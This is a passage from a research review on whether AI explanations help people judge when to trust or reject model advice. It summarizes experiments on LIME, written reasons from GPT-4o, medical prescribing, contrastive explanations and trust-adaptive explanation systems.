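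| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The true answers account for most of the advantage of examples when the AI was wrong. In 23 decisions, the model was wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the current case every time, and participants answered correctly in 20 of the 23. For the other 55 wrong predictions, people with examples were right 14 times (25 percent), only slightly better than people with LIME, at 16 of 78 (21 percent). This fits the formal argument, because true answers are information about model error that doesn't come from the model.

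LIME explanations also contained a sign that the model might be wrong, but people rarely used it. Sometimes the positive and negative contributions almost canceled out, which suggests a close call. The model was wrong in 41 of the 64 decisions where this happened most clearly and in 37 of the other 144. Yet participants corrected about a fifth of the wrong predictions in both groups, and few mentioned the pattern.

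The researchers also think LIME disrupted people's own judgment. In eight income decisions, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one after seeing a LIME explanation. In five of the eight, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In six other decisions, people abandoned a right answer that the AI shared, mostly because they objected to a detail in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature, but nobody did this when the explanation used examples.

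Examples may be especially useful to people who know little about a task. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 percent with examples. But people picked for a low first score are likely to do better the second time, so some of that gain is probably chance. The study was also small, most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

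More time with an explanation doesn't always help people catch a model's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67 percent of the time at both stages. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

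Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, varied participants' prior knowledge while keeping the task the same. In four experiments, some participants learned about an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and others learned about one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The second app used the same cases and numbers under technical labels, so that a person's weight became an "occupational exposure limit" and units of alcohol became pH.

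Participants studied 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a one-line explanation, such as "because she drank few units of alcohol." They then judged 16 new cases without the app's help. In two of the experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less put people over the limit. Celar and Byrne report 731 participants in total, although their groups add up to 720.

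| What participants studied | What they had to do | Agreement with the app, alcohol | Agreement with the app, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% |
| Correct decisions | Make their own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Reversed decisions | Predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% |
| Reversed decisions | Make their own decision | 43% | 53% |

People who knew something about the subject agreed more with a correct app and less with a reversed one. When they made their own decisions about driving, they chose the correct answer 63 percent of the time after studying the correct app. After studying the reversed app, they still chose the correct answer, and so disagreed with the app, 57 percent of the time. Sixteen wrong examples in a row had lowered their score by only about six points. They also rated the reversed explanations as less helpful than people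 who studied an app about chemicals did, where nothing looked obviously wrong.

The third row shows that prior knowledge can also hurt. These participants only had to predict the app's decision, whether or not it made sense. People who knew about alcohol did worse than chance because they kept expecting the app to be sensible. In terms of the three functions, their knowledge of the true boundary interfered with learning the model's boundary. They were also more confident than the people who judged chemicals. A loan officer could make the same mistake by assuming that the model treats long tenure as a reasonable person would, even after seeing explanations that show otherwise.

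The experiments don't show people catching a mistake in advice on the screen, because they couldn't see the app's decision when they made their judgments. Every group received explanations, so people might have resisted the reversed decisions just as well without them. An app that is always wrong is much easier to recognize than one that is occasionally wrong. In the two experiments on people's own decisions, Celar and Byrne excluded 108 participants with very firm views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. Their beliefs would have conflicted most with the app.

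Knowing a subject may matter less when the knowledge is patchy. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people in the fact-checking experiment agreed with the AI two to four percentage points less often on claims they already knew something about, but these differences were not statistically significant. Agreement is a poor test of whether knowledge helped, though, because the AI was right about only half of the claims. A person who accepted every right verdict and rejected every wrong one would have agreed with the AI 50 percent of the time, the same as someone who guessed at random.

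## When do explanations make the joint decision more accurate?

In the earlier example of 100 loan decisions, the officer was right 65 times alone and the model 75 times. An explanation could raise the officer's score by persuading the officer to follow the model more often, but following the model can't raise it above 75. To do better, the officer also has to reject some of the model's wrong answers. On average, people working with AI don't do better than the AI alone.

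### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scoring scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The result, Hedges' *g*, is 0 if the groups do equally well. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average member of one group outscores about 69 percent of the other.

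In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The table compares these results with those of the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
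|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For 2026, this second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. In the experiments that did, people gained more from AI that was better than they were (p = 0.007).

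The gain over people working alone was also larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations caused the larger gain, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better AI or different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory, and they mention no such advantage when the comparison is with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

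A fairer test gives everyone the same AI advice and adds an explanation for half the participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments of this kind, with 7,706 participants in total, and found that explanations added only a small gain. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. The 27 articles it covered all used tasks in which people choose between fixed options, as a loan officer does when approving or rejecting an application.

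A review by Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinics.

A small average effect could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some cases and hurt in others. There does seem to be room for explanations to improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments in which people judged written text with an AI's help. They estimated that explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10 percent in one and 15 percent in the other, if they had led people to fully use the information in the text.

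### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both effects. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each chose medicines for 15 patients, making 3,855 decisions in all. Each case had five options, one of them right. Students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right medicine. GPT-4o was right on 73.4 percent of the questions in the test bank. The students averaged 61.7 percent on a separate set of questions they answered without help.

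Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's written reasons. For a 68-year-old who had survived a heart attack, GPT-4o listed the patient's cholesterol and triglyceride readings, noted which were out of range, and compared how two drugs would affect them.

The table shows the average percentage that students gave to the right medicine after the advice. The last column shows what a student would have scored by putting all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice every time.

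| GPT-4o's advice | Advice alone | Advice and reasons | Difference | Copying GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 | 100% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 | 0% |
| All cases | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 | 73.3% |

In the first two rows, the reasons moved students closer to copying the recommendations. Students gained overall because copying would have raised their scores, but even with reasons they scored slightly lower than a student who copied. Trusting every recommendation a little more could have produced much the same pattern.

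The net effect depends on $p$, the share of cases in which the AI is right:

$$\text{net effect} = 6.3p - 4.9(1-p)$$

This gives a gain of 3.3 points at $p$ = 0.734 and zero at about $p$ = 0.44. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on balance with any AI that is right more often than that. But the effects would probably change, because people who noticed that an AI was often wrong would trust its reasons less.

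Khanna, Wang and colleagues' earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different figures in its introduction: a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, and a net gain of 3.2. These are inconsistent, because with GPT-4o's accuracy the first two imply a net gain of only about 1.9 points. The draft's main table already lists 6.3 and 4.9, which imply a net gain of 3.3, so the 4.3 and 4.6 are probably mistakes.

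Khanna and colleagues also tested whether probabilities would protect students from wrong advice. Half saw GPT-4o's top two options with a probability for each, such as 70 and 30 percent, and the rest saw a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among the rest. The researchers conclude that a convincing explanation turns the AI's uncertainty into false certainty. However, the difference between these drops is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw reasons, those who also saw probabilities were right more often after wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation (11.6 versus 7.3 percent).

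Other medical studies have found similar harm from wrong advice. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Association*) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice bad advice from a biased model. According to the University of Michigan, the explanations helped less than regulators hope. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

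An explanation can mislead even if it contains no mistakes. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged chest X-rays with an AI whose answers and explanations could each be right or wrong. Explanations helped when they and the answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was wrong, a correct explanation led people to agree with the AI. Similarly, an AI might predict that a loan applicant will default, citing large debts and a missed payment. Both facts could be true of an applicant who would repay, but a loan officer who confirms them could take this as a sign that the prediction is right.

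### When the person was already right

Explanations had very different effects on the medical students depending on whether their own first choice was right:

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Advice alone | Advice and reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
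| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Almost all the benefit and harm came from cases where either the student or GPT-4o was right and the other was wrong. In those cases, the reasons shifted students toward GPT-4o by about 14 points, regardless of which was right.

The recommendation changed students' accuracy much more than the reasons did. According to Khanna and colleagues' draft, 79.9 percent of students in the second row initially chose the right medicine. The recommendation alone lowered that share by about 44 points, and adding the reasons lowered it by another 14. In the third row, the share started at 8.4 percent. The recommendation raised it by about 66 points, and the reasons raised it by 14 more.

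The draft measures each student's certainty, which is distinct from accuracy, by adding the squares of the probabilities they gave to the five options. The sum is 0.2 for a student with no idea and 1 for one who is certain. The net effects below assume that GPT-4o is right 73 percent of the time.

| Certainty before the advice | Effect of reasons, advice right | Effect of reasons, advice wrong | Net effect |
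|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.1 | −3.7 | +2.7 |
| Second quarter | +4.6 | −5.3 | +1.9 |
| Third quarter | +7.6 | −7.8 | +3.4 |
| Highest quarter | +7.3 | −3.0 | +4.5 |

Students whose first choice was right lost 14.4 points. The draft's introduction wrongly attributes this loss to the least certain students and claims that they suffered most. Across the quarters, harm did not rise or fall steadily with certainty, and the reasons helped the most certain students more than anyone else.

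Khanna and colleagues then combined certainty with competence, which they measured as students' accuracy before the advice. Reasons helped confident but not very accurate students by 9.9 points overall. Accurate but unsure students gained 3.6 points when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Those two figures imply a net loss of about 0.7 points, although the draft lists a net gain of 1.0.

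Part of this contrast comes from the groups' different starting points. After wrong advice without reasons, the accurate but unsure students still had 22.4 percent on the right medicine, while the inaccurate but sure ones had only 8.6 percent and so couldn't have lost 12 points. There is also no statistically clear difference in harm between more and less competent students in the draft's regression.

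Experienced doctors may be less likely to be misled by explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language-model explanations of skin diagnoses on members of the public and primary care doctors. The explanations made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced doctors benefited in both cases. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review likewise found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. These results are compatible with those of Khanna and colleagues, because the students they call competent were only the more accurate half of a group still in training.

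### How accurate did students think the AI was?

Khanna and colleagues used the students' answers to work out how much accuracy they implicitly credited to GPT-4o. Take a student with no idea, who puts 20 percent on each medicine. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other options, Bayes' rule tells the student to put 73 percent on its recommendation. A student who puts 88 percent on it is treating the AI as 88 percent accurate. For any starting belief $p$ in the recommended medicine and final belief $q$, the implied accuracy is

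$$\mu = \frac{q(1-p)/4}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)/4}$$

The averages were:

| GPT-4o's advice | Advice alone | Advice and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

In the cases where the advice was right, students who saw reasons for it treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, the figure Khanna and colleagues emphasize. Students who saw no reasons overestimated its accuracy by 10.9 points in those cases, so the reasons added about four points to the overestimate.

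Some of the remaining excess may be reasonable, because a right answer can remind a student of something they learned, giving them good grounds to move further than the AI's average accuracy would justify. The 79.2 percent after wrong advice is clearer evidence of excessive trust, though it is only about six points above the AI's true accuracy.

The researchers also argue that reasons made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because reasons increased how far students moved their points more after wrong advice than after right advice. But wrong advice is more likely to contradict what a student thinks, so anything that makes students follow the AI more will increase movement more after wrong advice. In the table of implied accuracy, the gap between right and wrong advice is 8.1 points without reasons and 9.0 with them, which suggests students' judgment of the advice barely changed.

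### Easy and hard decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied whether explanations help people reject wrong advice on hard decisions as well as easy ones. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that most influenced its suggestion.

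The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If $a$ is the share who picked the most popular answer, then

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

A biography's difficulty is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if their answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography counts as easy if most people agree on an answer, even a wrong one. The analysis used 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66.

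People followed the wrong advice more often as difficulty rose, and this increase was steeper for those who saw highlights (p = 0.039). The table shows what the regression implies for three levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Share choosing the most popular answer | Odds of following wrong advice, without highlights relative to with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.4 times as high |
| 0.5 | 60% | About equal |
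| 0.66 | 47% | 0.7 times as high |

Highlights therefore helped people resist the AI's mistakes on biographies that were easy to judge without its help, but may have made things worse on the hardest ones. This fits the argument that people need some knowledge of their own to catch a model's mistakes, which is also how Zhang and colleagues explain their result.

The evidence for this pattern is modest. The corresponding interaction for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared each group with decisions made without AI. The harm from wrong advice did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights. They analyzed only the AI's mistakes, so they couldn't measure whether highlights helped people accept its right answers.

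A decision can also be hard because it takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. A bigger maze takes longer, but anyone who keeps going can find the one correct route. On the harder mazes, explanations that made the AI's route easy to check reduced over-reliance on the AI. A loan application is more like an ambiguous biography, since no amount of effort will show the officer for certain whether the applicant will repay.

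### Lists of features

In intensive care, doctors often have no agreed answer to check a recommendation against. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked under four conditions, which varied by patient: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommendation, and an AI's recommendation with a display of which features mattered most. That display, like the highlights in the biography experiment, was a form of feature attribution.

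| Average change from doses chosen without advice | Fluid (ml per hour) | Blood-pressure drug (mcg/kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with features | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but showing them the features did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

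Several doctors commented afterwards that the displayed features did not seem physiologically plausible. This conflict between the model's learned relations and the doctors' prior beliefs might have made them resist the advice. If other doctors found the features reassuring, the two effects could have canceled out in the average. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't record which features each doctor objected to before prescribing. They also didn't measure accuracy, because doctors disagree about the right doses for sepsis.

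### Written reasons

A written explanation can include more information than a feature's weight. GPT-4o's reasons in the heart patient's case included normal ranges and the effects of two drugs, which a student could check against what they had learned. In principle, this detail makes a mistake easier to spot, but it can also make a wrong answer sound well supported.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports both outcomes, on different tasks. In its staged experiment, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing shape in a grid. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected that answer.

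| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised participants' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Participants could see that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would have expected to score higher by copying it, but their first impressions made them less willing to do so. When their own answer differed from the AI's, the least confident people adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for the most confident.

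A second experiment gave 100 people similar puzzles, which the AI got right 60 percent of the time. People without help scored 24.6 percent. Four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with written reasons, a heatmap or probabilities. They scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and the differences among them were not significant.

In the third experiment, 80 people received logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly.

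| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last group was more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60 percent. People corrected 20 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers, whereas explanations that only made the AI more persuasive would have led them to correct fewer. This is probably because readers can compare a written argument with the question and notice a step that doesn't follow. An argument about shapes is harder to check because the reader has to translate each sentence back into a picture.

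These results need repeating on a larger scale. Each group had only 20 people, and nobody answered the questions without AI. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. The tasks also used different language models, and ChatGPT-5 may simply have written better explanations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was used for the puzzles.

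The next table shows how adding a written or visual explanation to the AI's advice changed accuracy in the three experiments that report it for both right and wrong advice:

| Experiment | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, written reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Shape puzzles, written reasons or heatmap | −2.8 | 0 |
| Law school questions, written reasons | +26.7 | +20.0 |

Making the reasons more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense if people beat the AI by rejecting some of its advice.

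Information about the AI's reliability may be more useful than reasons for its answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who classified cases without help averaged 78.0 percent accuracy. With the AI's decision alone they averaged 79.0 percent, which was not a significant improvement. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's confidence, they averaged 82.5 percent, a significant improvement.

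### Disagreement over answers and disagreement over features

In these experiments, explanations helped most when the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and did the most harm when the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right. They helped people reject wrong advice when people could check it against what they already knew, as with the easy biographies, or against the question itself, as on the law school test. The explanation's format, whether a list of features or a paragraph, seems to have mattered less than whether the reader could check it.

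It is harder to say what happens when someone disputes a particular feature, because few researchers recorded what people believed about features beforehand:

| Experiment | First answer before the advice | Beliefs about features |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Yes, as probabilities | No |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, staged puzzles | Yes, with confidence | No |
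| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, law school questions | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only from other participants | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Only from other doctors | Only in comments afterwards |

A person's first answer alone doesn't show whether they dispute a feature's importance. A medical student who rejected atorvastatin might have disagreed about the importance of triglycerides, or might have known something about the drug that the explanation left out.

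Bauer and colleagues asked real-estate experts about individual features, but found no significant difference in accuracy when the experts priced a final apartment without help. The main evidence that a disputed feature can make decisions less accurate therefore comes from the job counselors. Wan and colleagues had to infer those counselors' beliefs from other counselors' decisions.

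## Which designs help people and models settle a disagreement?

The job counselors could see that the model counted college as a risk, but the screen gave no reason for it. They had no way to answer back, and they never learned who had been right. Wan and colleagues conclude that showing people a disagreement is not enough, and they propose four remedies:

- Understanding means that counselors learn how the researchers trained the model and why college might go with longer unemployment.
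- Reciprocity means that the system takes account of what counselors already believe.
- Negotiability means that people can weigh the arguments, evidence and confidence on each side.
- A shared reality means that counselors find out how their cases ended, and where they and the model each went wrong.

Wan and colleagues did not test these remedies, but other researchers have tried designs that resemble them.

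### Explaining why a surprising feature is predictive

In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review, even though it sounds like praise. Buyers tend to mention fit when a part didn't fit, and see no need to when it did. Similarly, "problems" predicts a positive review, because satisfied buyers write things like "no more problems." A feature attribution shows only the word and its weight, so the reader has to guess the reason.

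Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested ways to explain why a word predicts a sentiment that people don't expect. They trained a simple model for each of five product categories, using 200,000 Amazon reviews per category. To find words that would puzzle people, they had a language model estimate how positive each predictive word sounds. Its estimates closely matched people's judgments of 600 words (r = .91), so designers might spot some likely conflicts before any user sees them.

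Each of 300 people then judged four puzzling words. One group had no help. The others had one of these aids, or the pie chart combined with one of the other two:

- a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- short phrases from both kinds of review, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes"

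Participants said whether the word indicated a positive or negative review and described situations in which a reviewer would use it that way. They also said whether an AI should treat the word as strong evidence.

Without an aid, people got the direction right half the time, no better than guessing. Only a quarter both got it right and wanted the AI to use the word. The pie chart improved both results, but it didn't make people significantly better at describing why a reviewer would use the word. The phrases improved those descriptions and also helped people judge the direction. Phrases and pie chart together improved all three results, and people rated the combination more helpful and trustworthy than having no aid. None of the aids made people more confident in their answers.

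The aids added a modest amount of time. People took longer to judge a word's direction with every aid except the pie chart alone, but only the full reviews on their own significantly lengthened the whole task.

The pie chart's success is a little worrying because it persuaded people to accept a relation they couldn't explain. A pie chart of the pneumonia patients with asthma would have been just as persuasive, and it would have supported sending them home. Qu and colleagues used only words that improved the model's predictions, so accepting them was always correct, and the study can't show whether any of these aids helps people reject a bad relation. Participants also never classified a review with the model's help, so we don't know whether understanding "fit" would have improved their decisions.

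A similar aid for the job counselors might show how many past graduates stayed unemployed for a year and describe a few typical cases. If most of those graduates had been looking only for work in a shrinking field, a counselor could ask whether their client was doing the same.

### Predicting what the person will think

To respond to a person's view, a system needs some estimate of it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), describes a system that predicts the answer people usually give, then explains how the AI's answer compares with it.

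The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, and enjoys indoor group activities. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI recommends pilates. It produces the explanation in four steps:

1. It scores every exercise by how well it suits the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The weights come from an expert's rankings of exercises for other characters, and the exercise with the highest score becomes the AI's recommendation.
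2. It scores the exercises again with weights fitted to the choices of ordinary people who had no help. The highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's becomes the predicted human choice.
3. It compares the two exercises on each component, using the expert's weights, and discards any component on which they tie.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the remaining components into a few sentences.

If $g_k(x, y)$ measures how well exercise $y$ suits character $x$ on component $k$, and $w_k$ is the expert's weight for that component, the third step calculates

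$$d_k = w_k\,\bigl[g_k(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - g_k(x, y_{\text{human}})\bigr]$$

With some invented scores for Natalie, already multiplied by the weights, this gives:

| Component | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Takes place indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The explanation would concede that resistance training builds more muscle, argue that pilates does more for flexibility, and leave out the indoor setting. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favor of pilates without mentioning resistance training.

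Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs below, then another five alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table shows scores on the final five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, and how often people followed the AI when it was wrong:

| Design | Right afterward, without help | Followed wrong advice |
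|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gap was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 14 assisted questions, at 56 and 58 percent. Both did much better than people without AI, who scored about 31 percent, but worse than the 71 percent they would have scored by always copying the AI.

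The contrast didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. Across the groups with AI, people were right on 14 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 29 percent for people who answered those questions alone. This was a hard test, because the researchers had the AI recommend the most popular wrong answer whenever it erred. The alternative on the screen was a less popular wrong answer, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right one.

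It is also unclear why the contrast improved learning. If it works by addressing what the person thinks, a contrast with the person's own first choice should work best. That version did no better than a contrast with a predicted choice, and its advantage over ordinary explanations was not significant. The effect may have been diluted because people saw an ordinary explanation when their first choice matched the AI's, which left nothing to contrast. The advantage of a predicted choice over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

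The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable than the others. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20 percent, but only from the groups with AI, which would make those groups look better. They also measured learning immediately after the task, so the study doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

The system's second step estimates how much weight ordinary people give each component, but the system uses those weights only to predict which exercise people will pick. Comparing them with the expert's weights would also show, for instance, that people undervalue flexibility. A similar system for loans would gain little from predicting the officer's answer, since the only alternative to "approve" is "refuse." Estimating the weight the officer gives to tenure would help more.

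### Deciding first and hearing the other side

One way to give people room to argue is to have them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, though people disliked it. But in their own study, people who chose an exercise first, and then read why the AI's choice was better, followed wrong advice as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. They also felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions than people who saw such a comparison before choosing. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed directly at someone's own choice is especially persuasive, which could cancel the benefit of deciding first.

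Another design presents evidence on both sides. In one fact-checking study that Buçinca and colleagues cite, people followed a language model's wrong verdicts less often when they saw its reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Buçinca and colleagues also describe evaluative AI, in which a person proposes an answer and the system critiques it. An interactive version lets people revise their hypothesis and see which evidence fits it. Of the designs discussed here, this comes closest to negotiation. A loan officer could propose that long tenure is a danger sign in the factory town, and the system could show the relevant repayment records.

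None of these studies recorded whether people disputed the role of a particular feature. Evidence for and against an answer might not settle such a dispute. A loan officer could read three reasons to approve a loan and three to refuse it without learning whether long tenure should count for or against approval.

### Adapting explanations to trust

People who distrust a model may need a reason to consider its advice, while people who trust it too much may need a reason to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that provides one or the other. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

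Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions. Without adaptation, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The adaptive system showed a short argument for the AI's answer when trust fell below 5, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The researchers tested each half separately on cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

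- At low trust, supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent and improved accuracy by 10 to 19 percent.
- At high trust, reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent.

When people saw the reasons for doubt, the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by at least 19 percent in every version of the experiment, so the reasons didn't just make people reject more of the AI's advice. In the version where over-reliance fell by only 10 percent, people must also have rejected less of its correct advice.

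Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Always showing supporting arguments lowered the doctors' accuracy. In the version with an overconfident AI, always showing reasons for doubt did harm when trust was high.

A final experiment, with 60 people, replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1. The model worked through each science question ten times, and the system gave its most frequent answer as the advice. If trust was high and any of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, the system showed that attempt's reasoning as the argument against the advice.

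| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right, trust low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice, trust low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, trust high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

A weakness of these comparisons is that the system changes people's trust as they go along, so the people with low trust in one group may differ from those in the other. For example, a good argument could restore the trust of the most reasonable skeptics, leaving the stubborn ones in the low-trust cases. Reading time may also explain some of the benefit at high trust, because simply making people wait 10 seconds before their final choice reduced over-reliance too.

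Two other ideas failed. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds did not reduce under-reliance. The message was also false, since the AI did no extra computation. The researchers then tried to infer trust from the history of each session instead of asking people to rate it. Their best estimates correlated only .51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. For now, people using such a system would have to keep rating their trust, which could become tiresome over a day of loan applications.

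A trust rating also covers the whole model, even when a conflict concerns only one feature. An officer who generally trusts the model but disputes its use of tenure would get reasons to doubt all its advice, including advice about applicants with short tenure.

### Finding out who was right

People in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments learned the correct answer after every problem, so they received far more feedback than the job counselors did. Yet they over-relied on the AI most when they trusted it most. Feedback on the AI's general accuracy evidently isn't enough for people to know which advice to reject.

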